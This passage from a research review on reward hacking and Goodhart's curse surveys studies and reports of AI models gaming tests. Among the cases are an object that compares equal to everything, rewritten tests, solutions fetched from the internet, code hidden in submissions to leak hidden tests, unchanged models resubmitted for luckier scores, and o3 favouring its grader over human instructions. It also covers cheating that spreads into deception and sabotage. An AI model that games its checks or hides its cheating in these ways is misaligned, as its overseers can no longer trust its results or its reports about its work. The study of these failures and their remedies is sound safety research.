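Here σ is the standard deviation of the gold score, K is the KL divergence, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The theorem assumes that gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution. Once K exceeds the second term, the comparisons contain too little information for further selection to raise the limit. Aouad and colleagues conclude that K should grow in step with log(pM). For best-of-n sampling, this means ten times as much data justifies about ten times as many answers per prompt.

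The theorem explains why the gains run out, but not why they reverse. Aouad and colleagues use a proxy in one part of the proof that equals the expected gold score given the comparisons, much like Smith and Winkler's revised estimates. Selecting harder by such a proxy can't lower the average gold score. A trained reward model has no such guarantee, so the gold score could fall, as it has in experiments. Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested their rule with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

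Khalaf and colleagues list four possible results of harder selection: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, and immediate decline. In experiments, they trained small proxies on up to 80,000 comparisons and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs the gold score rose and then fell. When a proxy was at odds with the gold score throughout, the best choice was not to select.

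They also claim to prove that the true reward can have at most one turning point under best-of-n sampling. As stated, this is too strong. Suppose answers in the top tenth by proxy score are worth 1 and the rest 0, except that answers ranking between the top 0.1% and the top 0.001% are also worth 0. The average value is 0.95 for the best of 50 answers, falls to 0.06 for the best of 5,000, then rises to almost 1 for the best of a million. The rare loophole in the section on overestimates produced the same pattern. A search for the highest true reward can therefore stop at a lower peak.

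### Programs that only pass the tests

When a language model learns to write code, its reward often comes from running its programs against a set of tests. Researchers can hold back a more complete set of tests and run the same programs on it, which gives a better stand-in for V than another reward model would.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models on programming-contest problems. The tests used for the reward were incomplete and contained three loopholes. One let a program return an object that registers as equal to anything it is compared with, so the program passed without solving the problem. The main 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on these tests rose to 86%, while its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

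Exploits explain only part of that fall. Programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed almost all the complete ones stayed above a quarter of the total only from about step 164, well after the peak. Before then, the model was writing more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones, so it was overfitting to the tests before it began to bypass them.

Beigi and colleagues also looked at how the model described a fixed set of exploits at different stages of training. At step 40, it treated 82% of them as correct solutions in its reasoning. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and called 74% incorrect. The reward did not require the model to distinguish a right answer from an accepted one, but it learned to describe the difference. This is closer to Turner's "evaluation-child" than to a habit that the model can't recognise, though written reasoning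 is an imperfect guide to why a model acts as it does.

The highest possible score in this setting is 1, so an exploit can't outscore a correct program on any one problem, but it can have a higher average across many. A model that solves half the problems honestly averages 0.5, while a trick that works on every problem averages 1. This form of Goodhart's curse therefore doesn't require heavy-tailed errors, only a loophole that works on many problems and problems hard enough to make honest solutions less reliable.

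Other evidence also points to reinforcement learning as a cause. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks and links reinforcement learning to much higher rates of exploitation, though other differences between the models could account for some of the gap. *Countdown-Code* (2026) follows single models through training. One 7-billion-parameter coding model's rate of exploit-like solutions rose from 4% to 41% after it learned from examples and then went through reinforcement learning. These rates come from HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training environment, so the behaviour carried over to other tasks.

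The largest set of runs comes from Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. In 325 runs, they trained models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on coding tasks with known loopholes, and recorded the first step in which at least half of the attempts were exploits. Some models that exploited loopholes more often at the start took longer to reach that point, so the initial rate did not determine the timing, which also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. Models reached it sooner when they made more attempts per problem, as Goodhart's curse would predict, since each extra attempt is another chance to find the loophole and be rewarded for it.

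Deng and colleagues also found that ordering the problems from easy to hard made exploitation worse. The number of attempts is therefore not the only thing that affects how soon a model settles on a loophole, and a model that rarely uses loopholes before training is not necessarily a safer starting point.

### Sudden changes and extreme solutions

The experiments so far are mainly about overestimation. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, come closer to edge instantiation. They trained agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated settings: road traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. Each flawed reward was a proxy for a reward they had chosen as the true one. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

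Pan and colleagues tested nine proxy rewards, and larger networks did worse on the true reward with five of them. In four of those five cases, the drop was abrupt and came with a change in behaviour. Because the researchers built the proxies themselves, five out of nine is not an estimate of how often real proxies fail.

In the clearest case, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, but the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merge and slow the traffic a little, while larger ones stop the car on the ramp and leave its passengers stuck.

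Some invented speeds show why stopping scores better than merging. If merging slows all eleven cars to 24 metres per second, the average is 24. If the car stops and the other ten go at 30, the average is about 27. One stationary car lowers the average only slightly, however long its passengers wait.

A solution is measurably extreme if it sets something the system controls at or near its maximum or minimum. By that standard, the results are mixed.

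| Setting | What the system did | Was it extreme? |
|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic | Stopped its car on the ramp | Yes, its speed was zero |
| Riverraid, with a reward for surviving without shooting | Used a bug that holds the plane still | Yes, the plane did not move, though only because of the bug |
| Epidemic | Imposed restrictions earlier | No, average restrictions stayed low |
| Blood glucose | Gave more insulin | Not clearly, since a higher dose need not be near the limit |
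| Contest programs | Returned an object that equals everything | Not by this standard, but it was unusual |

The epidemic and glucose cases count as failures because of the true rewards Pan and colleagues chose. The larger epidemic network kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but it acted before the public could see much illness, and the true reward included a political penalty for that. The larger glucose network reduced the patient's risk but made treatment more expensive, and the true reward was based on the cost to a poorer patient. Someone with different priorities could prefer the larger network in both cases.

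A developer who checked only the correlation between proxy and true reward would have approved several of the proxies that failed. The correlation was strongly positive in most of the settings, even among the behaviours of the trained agents. The main exception was the merging car, where it was negative.

The sudden changes support Yudkowsky's claim that good behaviour from a weaker system can give false reassurance. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes a newer example within a single training run. For about the first 10 steps, a coding model tries to rewrite its tests and fails. It then mostly attempts honest solutions until about step 25, when it returns to exploiting the tests and succeeds. The pattern appeared in two models, with five random seeds each. A check at step 20 would have looked reassuring, although the failed attempts in the first 10 steps would have warned anyone who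 read them.

All these searches were narrow compared with the one in Yudkowsky's argument. Choosing the best of 60,000 answers only selects from text that a model already writes. The traffic agent could only change the speed of its car, and the coding models mostly found loopholes that researchers already knew about. None of the systems could have built anything like molecular smiley faces, so the fact that none did is weak evidence against edge instantiation. The stationary car confirms that optimizing a flawed score can push a variable to its limit, but not how often this would happen with a much wider range of policies.

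### One model, three time horizons

Errors in a score also matter when people use the score to judge a finished model. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, summarises a model's ability with a *time horizon*. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person needs.

In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

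| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. METR considers none of them a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

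The standard method of counting every attempt that involved cheating as a failure can underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. But counting those attempts as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. METR used other test results and the long-term trend to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly ahead of the best existing models on software and research tasks.

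The result shows how much a score can differ from the ability it is meant to measure, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. METR did not select GPT-5.6 Sol from a large set of models by its time horizon, and it does not attribute the cheating to a particular part of training. METR also says in its post that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

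METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. METR would be more worried by a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

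## Do trained systems find a similar route when one is forbidden?

Developers who catch a model cheating, as METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol, usually try to stop it. They can add an instruction, restrict what the model can access, deduct points or retrain it. If nearest unblocked strategy describes trained systems, the cheating should return in a similar form that the patch doesn't cover. To test this, someone has to observe a bad behaviour, patch it and record what the system does next, so a report of a single exploit isn't enough.

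### Ofria's digital organisms

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes how Charles Ofria of Michigan State University did this by accident, with populations of small programs that copied themselves. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster and so copied themselves faster. Ofria wanted to study how populations cope with harmful mutations, and gains in speed would have confused the results. So whenever a program mutated, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

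Copying rates stayed level for a while and then rose. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then copied quickly in the main population.

He changed the test so that its inputs varied as they did in the main environment. This helped, but rates kept rising because the programs now performed the tasks that made them faster at random times. A program that does a task half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow when the system tests it, and it can still do the task after the test.

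Ofria's last patch worked by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and removing, in real time, any program that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

Both evasions were close substitutes for the banned behaviour because each kept the fast copying and hid it from the test. Mutation produced the variants and selection kept the ones that passed, without any program comparing strategies. The final patch worked because it monitored the programs where they did their copying, instead of relying on a brief test elsewhere.

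Lehman and colleagues include other cases where a patch led to a new exploit. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump and scored them by the height of their centre of gravity, and some became tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground. Some creatures, still relying on height, grew into a heavy head on a long pole and flipped over, which lifted that block without a jump. In a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the program put every atom at the same point. After the physicists patched their model, the search broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

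In other cases a single patch was enough. Some simulated animals were supposed to learn which foods were poisonous, but because food and poison always alternated, they ate every other item. Randomising the order fixed this. In a video game, robots had learned to wiggle up walls because of a bug in the game engine. Once the developers fixed the bug, the robots went round the walls.

We can't estimate how often patches fail from these stories, because the organisers chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising, and a patch that works at once isn't surprising. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 more from modern machine learning, with the same limitation. They also distinguish flawed rewards from environments that allow something the developers thought impossible. This matters for patching, because changing the reward won't fix a flaw in the environment.

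### Why might a failure come back?

A failure that returns after a patch may be a substitute for the one the patch blocked. The system, or the process that trains it, searches for whatever still scores well, so banning one route leads it to the next-best one.

The similar route may also be a behavior that the model had already learned and that the patch didn't affect. A model can learn several exploits in training, or one exploit that it uses in many settings. Blocking one exploit, or its use in one setting, leaves the others as common as before. In the same way, the robot in an earlier example would have broken the blue vase whether or not its owner had banned breaking white ones.

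Or the model may have misunderstood its instructions. "Pass all the tests, but don't cheat", for example, leaves room for disagreement about what counts as cheating.

Only the first explanation is nearest unblocked strategy as Yudkowsky describes it, but all three can produce the same log, in which a patch is followed by another failure.

### Telling a model not to cheat

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reports adding instructions to a programming task on which OpenAI's model o3 often cheated. METR ran the task 20 times with each wording and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Rogero's report for MIRI, *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), reproduces the rates.

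Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in two sets of programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification. They told models to follow the specification, so a model could pass only by violating its instructions, and its pass rate was its cheating rate. One set consisted of short problems that each needed a single function, and the other of repairs to real software with many files.

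| Model and task | Change | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, METR's task | "Please do not cheat" | 80% | 80% |
| o3, METR's task | "Please do not reward hack" | 80% | 70% |
| o3, METR's task | Request to use only methods the designer likely intended | 80% | 95% |
| GPT-5, short problems | Stricter instructions | 92% | 1% |
| o3, short problems | Stricter instructions | over 85% | 33% |
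| GPT-5, software repairs | Stricter instructions | 66% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, software repairs | Stricter instructions | 55% | 50% |
| GPT-5, software repairs | A way to give up | 54% | 9% |
| o3, software repairs | A way to give up | 49% | 12% |

METR calls the effect of its instructions "nearly negligible". With 20 runs per wording, a measured rate of 70% is consistent with a true rate from about 48% to 85%, so the small differences between wordings, including the apparent rise to 95%, mean little. In a further version, METR told o3 that researchers would use its work to fight Alzheimer's disease, and o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

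Misunderstanding doesn't explain this well. METR showed o3 one of its own plans for cheating on another task and asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention. o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, o3 reliably said that its cheating was what the user wanted. METR recorded whether o3 planned to cheat, but not how, so we can't tell from the rates whether o3 repeated an exploit or substituted another.

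The results on short problems suggest the opposite. Every version of the instructions told the model not to modify the tests, but the loosest also told it to pass all of them, which it could do only by working around the specification. The strictest told it to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test, and not to shape its code to pass. The strictest version removed almost all of GPT-5's cheating. Much of the apparent determination to cheat was a response to unclear instructions.

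Similar guidance did little on software repairs. One likely reason is that the agent had to continue for a fixed number of turns, with an error message after each failed submission, so it couldn't stop. Zhong and colleagues then gave the models a phrase they could use to end the task and ask for a human. Cheating by GPT-5 and o3 fell sharply, but Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.

That patch adds an acceptable option without banning anything, so a model that can't pass honestly can take that option instead of another exploit. Arbital's rounds of patching never add such an option, because each round only subtracts points.

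### Closing off a route

Zhong and colleagues also tried restricting access to the tests. When models could read the tests but not change them, they could no longer cheat by editing them, but some still cheated in other ways, such as writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but the models did worse on the original versions of the tasks.

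The cheating that continued under the read-only rule looks like substitution, but the models may have cheated in the same ways without it. As with the robot and its vases, the rule caused substitution only if the models used the other methods more often than they did without the rule.

Claude Opus 4.1's response to the lock is evidence against full substitution. Before the lock, Opus 4.1 cheated mostly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used a wider mix of methods. The lock was particularly effective at reducing Opus 4.1's cheating, which would have fallen much less if the model had readily switched to another method.

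The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes a clearer case of substitution. The Qwen team trained a coding model to repair bugs in real software, and the material for some tasks included the fix that human programmers had later written. Researchers already knew about this leak. Later in training, the model developed many new ways of cheating by fetching the fix from the internet. These were close substitutes, since the model still copied the official answer and changed only how it obtained it. A model that could read the fix locally would have had little reason to go online for it, so habit is a less likely explanation here.

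The team then blocked any command that combined network access with a link to a software repository, and told the model why. After reading through the model's attempts, they reported that cheating was "effectively eliminated". This broader ban, which covered what the substitutes had in common, seems to have worked where the narrow one failed. The evidence is the developers' own reading, and they did not publish cheating rates from before and after the ban.

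Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a way to look for substitutes before they appear in training. A dedicated agent probes each training environment for exploits. It found many that the developers had never seen in training and that their existing safeguards missed. The developers patched these and reran the agent until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

This is a direct counterexample to the idea that patching never ends, but only for that agent. A stronger searcher might find more, and the model may become one during training. The developers evidently allow for this, because they also audit the model throughout training. It also helps that a coding environment has a limited number of files, commands and network connections, whereas nearest unblocked strategy requires a domain too rich for anyone to check.

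Image classifiers can behave similarly without any planning or commands. A classifier may learn shortcuts, which are features that predict the right label in training but not elsewhere. Suppose most training photographs of cows show grass and also carry a farm's watermark. If a developer teaches the classifier to ignore grass, it may rely more on the watermark. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports that researchers documented this in 2023 as the Whac-a-Mole effect. According to the paper, the effect doesn't occur if training includes edited images that vary every shortcut, because the classifier can then rely only on the cow.

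### Changing what training reinforces

Instructions and locked files leave the model as it is, but developers can also change the signal that trains it. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, two coding models ended up exploiting their tests in 79% and 75% of cases without any intervention. The researchers then adjusted how strongly training reinforces each answer, and the better of two versions of this change reduced exploitation to 18% and 16%.

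The models also became better programmers. The smaller one's score on LeetCode problems rose from 11.5 to 20.1 and the larger one's from 14.0 to 24.5, and both improved on two other sets of problems. These gains indicate that the patch pushed the models at least partly towards solving problems as intended, and not only towards exploits that the researchers failed to count. The exploit rates don't show whether the remaining exploits were old or new.

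A patch can also work in one setting and not in another. Anthropic's November 2025 paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks during training. As Rogero summarises it, these models also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further training on human feedback covered conversations, and it removed the bad behaviour from casual ones but not from more complex tasks. Nothing here suggests the models replaced one bad behaviour with another.

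Anthropic had more success with *inoculation prompting*, which reverses the usual patch by telling the model during training that exploiting the loophole is fine. The model still cheats, but it learns to do so as a way of following instructions, and developers remove the permission afterwards. *Countdown-Code* reports an example in which two small models used the loophole nearly 100% of the time while the prompt described it, and almost never after the researchers deleted the description.

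If the models had been searching for the highest score, they would have had the same reason to use the loophole after the deletion, provided they still remembered it. Their behaviour seems to have depended on the instruction, which makes a habit tied to context more likely than a general drive to exploit.

The results are less settled for the wider problems that Anthropic found. Golechha, Black and Bloom, of the UK AI Security Institute, ran their own study of whether learning to cheat leads to other misbehaviour. They say it is hard to conclude much about inoculation prompting from their experiments, because rates of misbehaviour were low and error bars were wide. Rogero adds that nobody has a good understanding of why the method works and that other researchers have found gaps in it.

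Developers can also penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. METR warns that this may teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses, and would prefer that developers fix the scoring function.

### A patch for every loophole

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest thing to an experiment on Yudkowsky's rounds of patching, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They built 72 simulated settings governed by written rules, such as financial regulations. One language model proposes a plan, and another works out what the plan would achieve and scores it. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, their system writes a patch to close it, adds the patch to the rules, and continues training. A plan that breaks any patch earns no reward.

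In 32 of the settings, Liu and colleagues took real regulations, removed amendments that had closed known loopholes, and measured how many of those loopholes the model rediscovered. Each method in the table had the same number of attempts.

| Method | Sees the patches? | Learns between attempts? | Known loopholes found |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large batch of plans | No | No | 54% |
| Repeated prompting | Yes | No | 43% |
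| Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | 61% |

Systems found the most loopholes when they were trained with patches. Liu and colleagues report that patches written by language models often block only a shallow version of an exploit and leave the underlying mechanism intact. New, increasingly subtle loopholes keep appearing, and they are close substitutes in Yudkowsky's sense.

In the top row, a model that never saw a patch still produced plans that used more than half of the known loopholes. So if a second loophole turns up after someone patches the first, the patch may have had nothing to do with it. Showing the model the patches without training it reduced the number of loopholes it found. Measuring how much the patches themselves redirect the search would require training a model without patches, which none of the three methods does.

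The reward also favours the predicted result. A plan earns a bonus if it obeys every patch and beats the best score so far, so training rewards the model for finding whatever the patches miss. The experiment shows that training can find substitutes when they exist and earn a high reward. It is weaker evidence about systems whose developers don't reward them for getting round each new rule. The consequences are also simulated, although human checkers agreed with 93 of 100 judgements about whether a plan used a particular loophole.

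### Ten failures reduced

The strongest evidence that patches can generalise comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). They chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking. For each failure, a team of AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing and testing many methods for retraining a small open model, and kept the ones that scored best.

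Each score combined three to five benchmarks that tested the same failure in different ways. For jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests, the benchmarks used three kinds of attack. Chen and colleagues in effect multiplied the improvements together, so a method that left any one benchmark unimproved scored zero. They rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

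They tested generalisation in three ways:

- On a benchmark that the agents never saw, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- In Petri, an automated audit that puts a model through adversarial conversations, the chosen method did better for almost every failure and length of conversation.
- The gains on the unseen benchmark also held when they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

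A model that had swapped one form of sycophancy for another should have done badly on the first two tests, so the result is evidence against quick substitution, at least among the forms these tests cover. Breadth mattered, because methods the agents developed against a single benchmark did not generalise. This agrees with the other evidence that narrow patches leave similar failures in place.

The full set-up reduced sycophancy but did not remove it, closing only 23% and 29% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score in two comparisons. The best result for each failure is also the highest of about 150 noisy scores, so it is too high on average, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. This is the optimizer's curse, and some agents exploited it. In 26 of 1,601 attempts, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. The audit results are more trustworthy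 because nobody used them to choose the methods.

It is harder to tell whether other failures increased. When the agents worked on one failure at a time, the checks for side effects covered general abilities, so they wouldn't have caught an increase in one of the other nine failures. Chen and colleagues say that fixing one failure can worsen another. In a later experiment on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they therefore worked on all ten together and rejected any method that made one of them significantly worse. The best method reached 65% on the audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Side effects did occur among the rejected methods, so the good result depends on measuring the right side effects and discarding the methods that cause them. In this experiment the audit was also the score the agents were optimising, so it was no longer an independent test.

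Liu and colleagues found that new loopholes kept appearing, while Chen and colleagues found improvements that generalised. These results are compatible because the models were under different pressures. In the simulated regulations, the model was still rewarded for outcomes that loopholes served. The retraining against sycophancy contained no such reward, so there was no pressure to return to the old behaviour. Yudkowsky's scheme assumes that the original score stays in place after patches are added. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is when that pressure would return.

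### Experiments that separate the explanations

Each of the three explanations predicts something different if researchers change one thing at a time.

| Experiment | Search for substitutes | Habit the patch missed | Misunderstood instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count every exploit with and without the patch | Other exploits become more common | Other exploits stay as common as before | Exploits the wording seems to allow continue |
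| Make cheating visibly worthless | Cheating stops | Cheating continues for a while | Cheating may continue |
| State the same ban more clearly | Little change, or a move to another route | Little change | Cheating falls |

*ImpossibleBench* comes closest to the last row, and its results vary by task. Clearer instructions nearly ended GPT-5's cheating on short problems but hardly affected its cheating on software repairs, so misunderstanding explains much of the cheating on the short problems.

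METR's suggestive evidence for the middle row comes from a programming task on which models often tried to read answers that didn't exist. METR thinks the models may have learned to do this by cheating in training. But they wrongly assumed the answers were there, so a model searching for a high score could have done the same. The task would distinguish between these explanations only if the model knew there was nothing to find.

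The first row needs separate counts for each exploit, but many studies report a single cheating rate. Rogero's report says that agents often escalate when developers close one way to cheat, but most of its examples come from different models, companies and tests. It also mentions incidents in 2026 in which agents exceeded their authorised scope. In one case, this happened again after developers had closed an earlier route, but we can't compare that with what would have happened without the patch.

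OpenAI and Apollo Research together tried another design, which Rogero also summarises. They trained versions of o3 to hold particular beliefs about what the user, the developer and the grading program each preferred, then set the grader's preferences against the human's instructions. o3 strongly favoured the grader, and increasingly so as training progressed. Neither a misunderstood instruction nor a fixed habit of using one exploit easily explains this, because the model's behaviour followed whatever it believed the grader preferred. Such a model would have a reason to look for a substitute for a banned exploit, provided it believed the grader would still reward one.

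## Does a remedy for one failure work for the others?

The patches described so far each targeted a particular kind of misbehaviour. Alignment researchers have also proposed more general remedies, which change how hard a system searches, how sure it is of its goal, or which options it may consider. These remedies also help test whether overestimates, harmful extremes and bad substitutes have a single cause. If a remedy cures one and leaves another untouched, that is evidence that their causes differ. Success with all three is weaker evidence of a single cause, because one remedy can relieve problems that have different causes.

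### Picking at random from the best few

Someone who asks an AI to paint a car pink wants it to paint one car and stop. Yudkowsky calls this behaviour *mild optimisation* in Arbital's *Mild optimization*. It differs from satisficing, which accepts any good-enough plan, including an extreme one.

The best-known design for a mild optimiser is the *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor introduced while working at MIRI. The announcement of her work, MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes how it chooses. The designers start with a trusted distribution over actions, such as the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. The quantilizer ranks these actions by U, keeps the top fraction q, and picks one at random. With q = 1, it imitates the person. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to things the person might do.

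*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple. Someone who takes an apple at random is very likely to get a good one, even if they can't vouch for any particular apple.

The guarantee has a short proof. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and c(a) its hidden cost, meaning the harm that U leaves out. Dropping the actions outside the top fraction makes the others more likely, but by a factor of at most 1/q. If c(a) is never negative, then

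average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × average cost under the trusted distribution.

With q = 0.01, a disaster that the person would cause once in a million decisions happens at most once in ten thousand, even if nobody knows which actions lead to it.

Taylor also proved, as the forum post *When to use quantilization* explains, that the quantilizer gets the highest U of any strategy that makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as the trusted distribution does. If hidden costs could be anywhere, making an action t times as likely risks t times the average cost, so this limit also caps the risk. A maximiser has no useful limit because it always takes one action, however unlikely a person would be to take it. Deducting points for unusual actions doesn't solve this, since the system still tends to settle on one action.

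This limit is much stricter than the KL penalty discussed earlier. In the example with heavy-tailed rewards, a language model raised the frequency of scores above a million from once in 10¹⁸ attempts to once in 100,000 while hardly changing the KL divergence. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 could make such outputs at most 100 times as common as they were originally.

### What the guarantee assumes

Choosing q means trading a higher score against a larger possible loss. Suppose U has a standard normal distribution over the person's actions, and the average hidden loss from those actions is 0.01.

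| q | Average U | Largest possible average hidden cost | Guaranteed average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 0.1 | 1.65 |
| 0.03 | 2.27 | 0.33 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 10 | −6.63 |

The best of these guarantees comes from q = 0.03. But the designers can find that value only if they know the average hidden cost, and they left that cost out of U because they overlooked it or couldn't measure it. If the average hidden cost is really 0.1, q = 0.03 guarantees only −1.07, which is worse than imitation. *Embedded Agency* raises the same difficulty about estimating the error and deciding how much risk to accept.

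The proof also assumes that hidden effects are harmful or neutral. Suppose half of a person's actions have unnoticed benefits worth 100 points and the other half have unnoticed harms worth 100. The hidden effects average zero, yet a quantilizer with q = 0.5 loses 100 points every time if the harmful half scores higher on U. *When to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden effects can be unlimited in both directions, only imitation has a guarantee. If hidden losses cannot exceed a known amount, maximising U may be better.

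Repeated decisions weaken the limit quickly. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can make one action ten times as likely, but over ten decisions it can make a particular sequence ten billion times as likely. A plan made of ordinary steps may then be one that no person would ever carry out. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions in settings with a finite number of situations and actions. Its algorithm finds the policy in a reasonable time, but it assumes that the harm from each decision is independent of the others, which would be false for a plan that builds toward harm over many decisions.

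### One limit for three failures

Within these assumptions, quantilizing reduces the damage from all three failures. In the earlier example, a loophole added 20 points to one option in a thousand, and a search over 10,000 options almost always picked the loophole. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks it a tenth of the time, because these options make up a tenth of the top 1%. Harmful extremes also stay rare if people rarely choose them. The same limit applies to a whole group of substitutes. If a person would give someone heroin, cocaine or some unlisted equivalent once in a million decisions, the quantilizer does one of these at most once in ten thousand, without anyone having to ban each drug.

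Quantilizing works against all three failures because it limits the search, and each failure occurs only when a search finds the bad option. This doesn't show that they have the same cause. A lower speed limit reduces crashes from both worn tyres and drunk driving, but replacing the tyres doesn't prevent crashes caused by drinking.

Quantilizing also sacrifices value when the errors are harmless. With independent, normally distributed values and errors, picking the highest-scoring of a million options gave an average V of 3.4, while picking at random from the top 1% gives 1.9. The quantilizer still overestimates what it will get, by 1.9 on average, so it reduces the optimizer's curse but doesn't remove it.

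Best-of-n sampling, which developers already use, has a similar limit. It makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, because an answer can win only if it is among the n samples. Gao and colleagues' experiments, in which stricter selection first improved answers and then made them worse, are therefore indirect evidence for mild optimisation. In 2025 Khalaf and colleagues found cases where the best choice was not to select at all, which corresponds to q = 1. These results support milder selection of single answers but don't show how to build an agent that quantilizes over long plans. In a reply to a reader of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter, the writer calls training a quantilizer an open problem and instead proposes risk-averse AIs, which would value each further gain less than the last.

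Yudkowsky's main worry is that a mild optimiser will hand the job to a maximiser, as a satisficer might. A quantilizer is less likely to do this, provided that building a maximiser is rare in the trusted distribution. Arbital treats this as the design's important advance, but Yudkowsky points out that even a lazy person might build an AI to save effort, if they were intelligent enough. A distribution based on human behaviour will include delegating to powerful AI systems if people commonly do so. He also notes that very good long-run outcomes may be improbable by default, in which case a quantilizer would tend to miss them.

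### A system that is unsure of its goal

Another proposal keeps the search strong but makes the system treat its goal as something it has yet to learn. U is then its current estimate of the formal target T. Proponents hope that U will be most uncertain where it differs most from V, so that a cautious system will avoid those places.

Arbital describes how this could work at first and then fail. The designers define human values as some function of human brains. While the AI knows little about brains, it treats human behaviour as evidence about T, so it listens when people tell it not to kill the cat. Later it scans a brain in enough detail to calculate T exactly. Under the designers' definition, T is highest when people get heroin, because that is what brains "maximally want". People shout at the AI to stop, but it learns nothing new about T from their shouting.

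Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the AI at first sees a 60% chance that giving people heroin is worth 100 points and a 40% chance that it is worth −1,000 points. The expected score is −340, so the AI leaves the heroin alone. After the scan, it is certain of the 100 points and gives people heroin, so the protection is gone. The AI is right about T, because learning closed the gap between U and T, but the gap between T and V is as wide as before.

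The system's uncertainty therefore helps with all three failures as long as it covers the designers' mistakes. It can prevent an overestimate, a bad extreme, or a substitute for a banned drug. Once it no longer covers those mistakes, it helps only with errors of estimation, as the Bayesian correction does.

The designers could try to make the AI's doubts permanent. Yudkowsky replies that if no evidence can resolve its uncertainty about T, shouting "stop" can't change its mind either. The designers could instead make the AI so averse to risk that it avoids anything that might be bad by V. He expects such an AI never to act, or its programmers to lose patience and switch off the caution in cases that look safe. The search would then find any flaw in their definition of "safe". These arguments count against the extreme versions of both proposals, but they don't rule out a system that remains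 partly unsure and still learns from people's objections.

### Patches as evidence

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, wanted systems to learn from patches as well as obey them. In 2017 he suggested that the cleaning robot from an earlier section should work out what its bans on breaking white, blue and red vases have in common and stop breaking vases altogether. He hoped that a varied enough set of patches would let an AI infer very different rules, such as not imprisoning small children.

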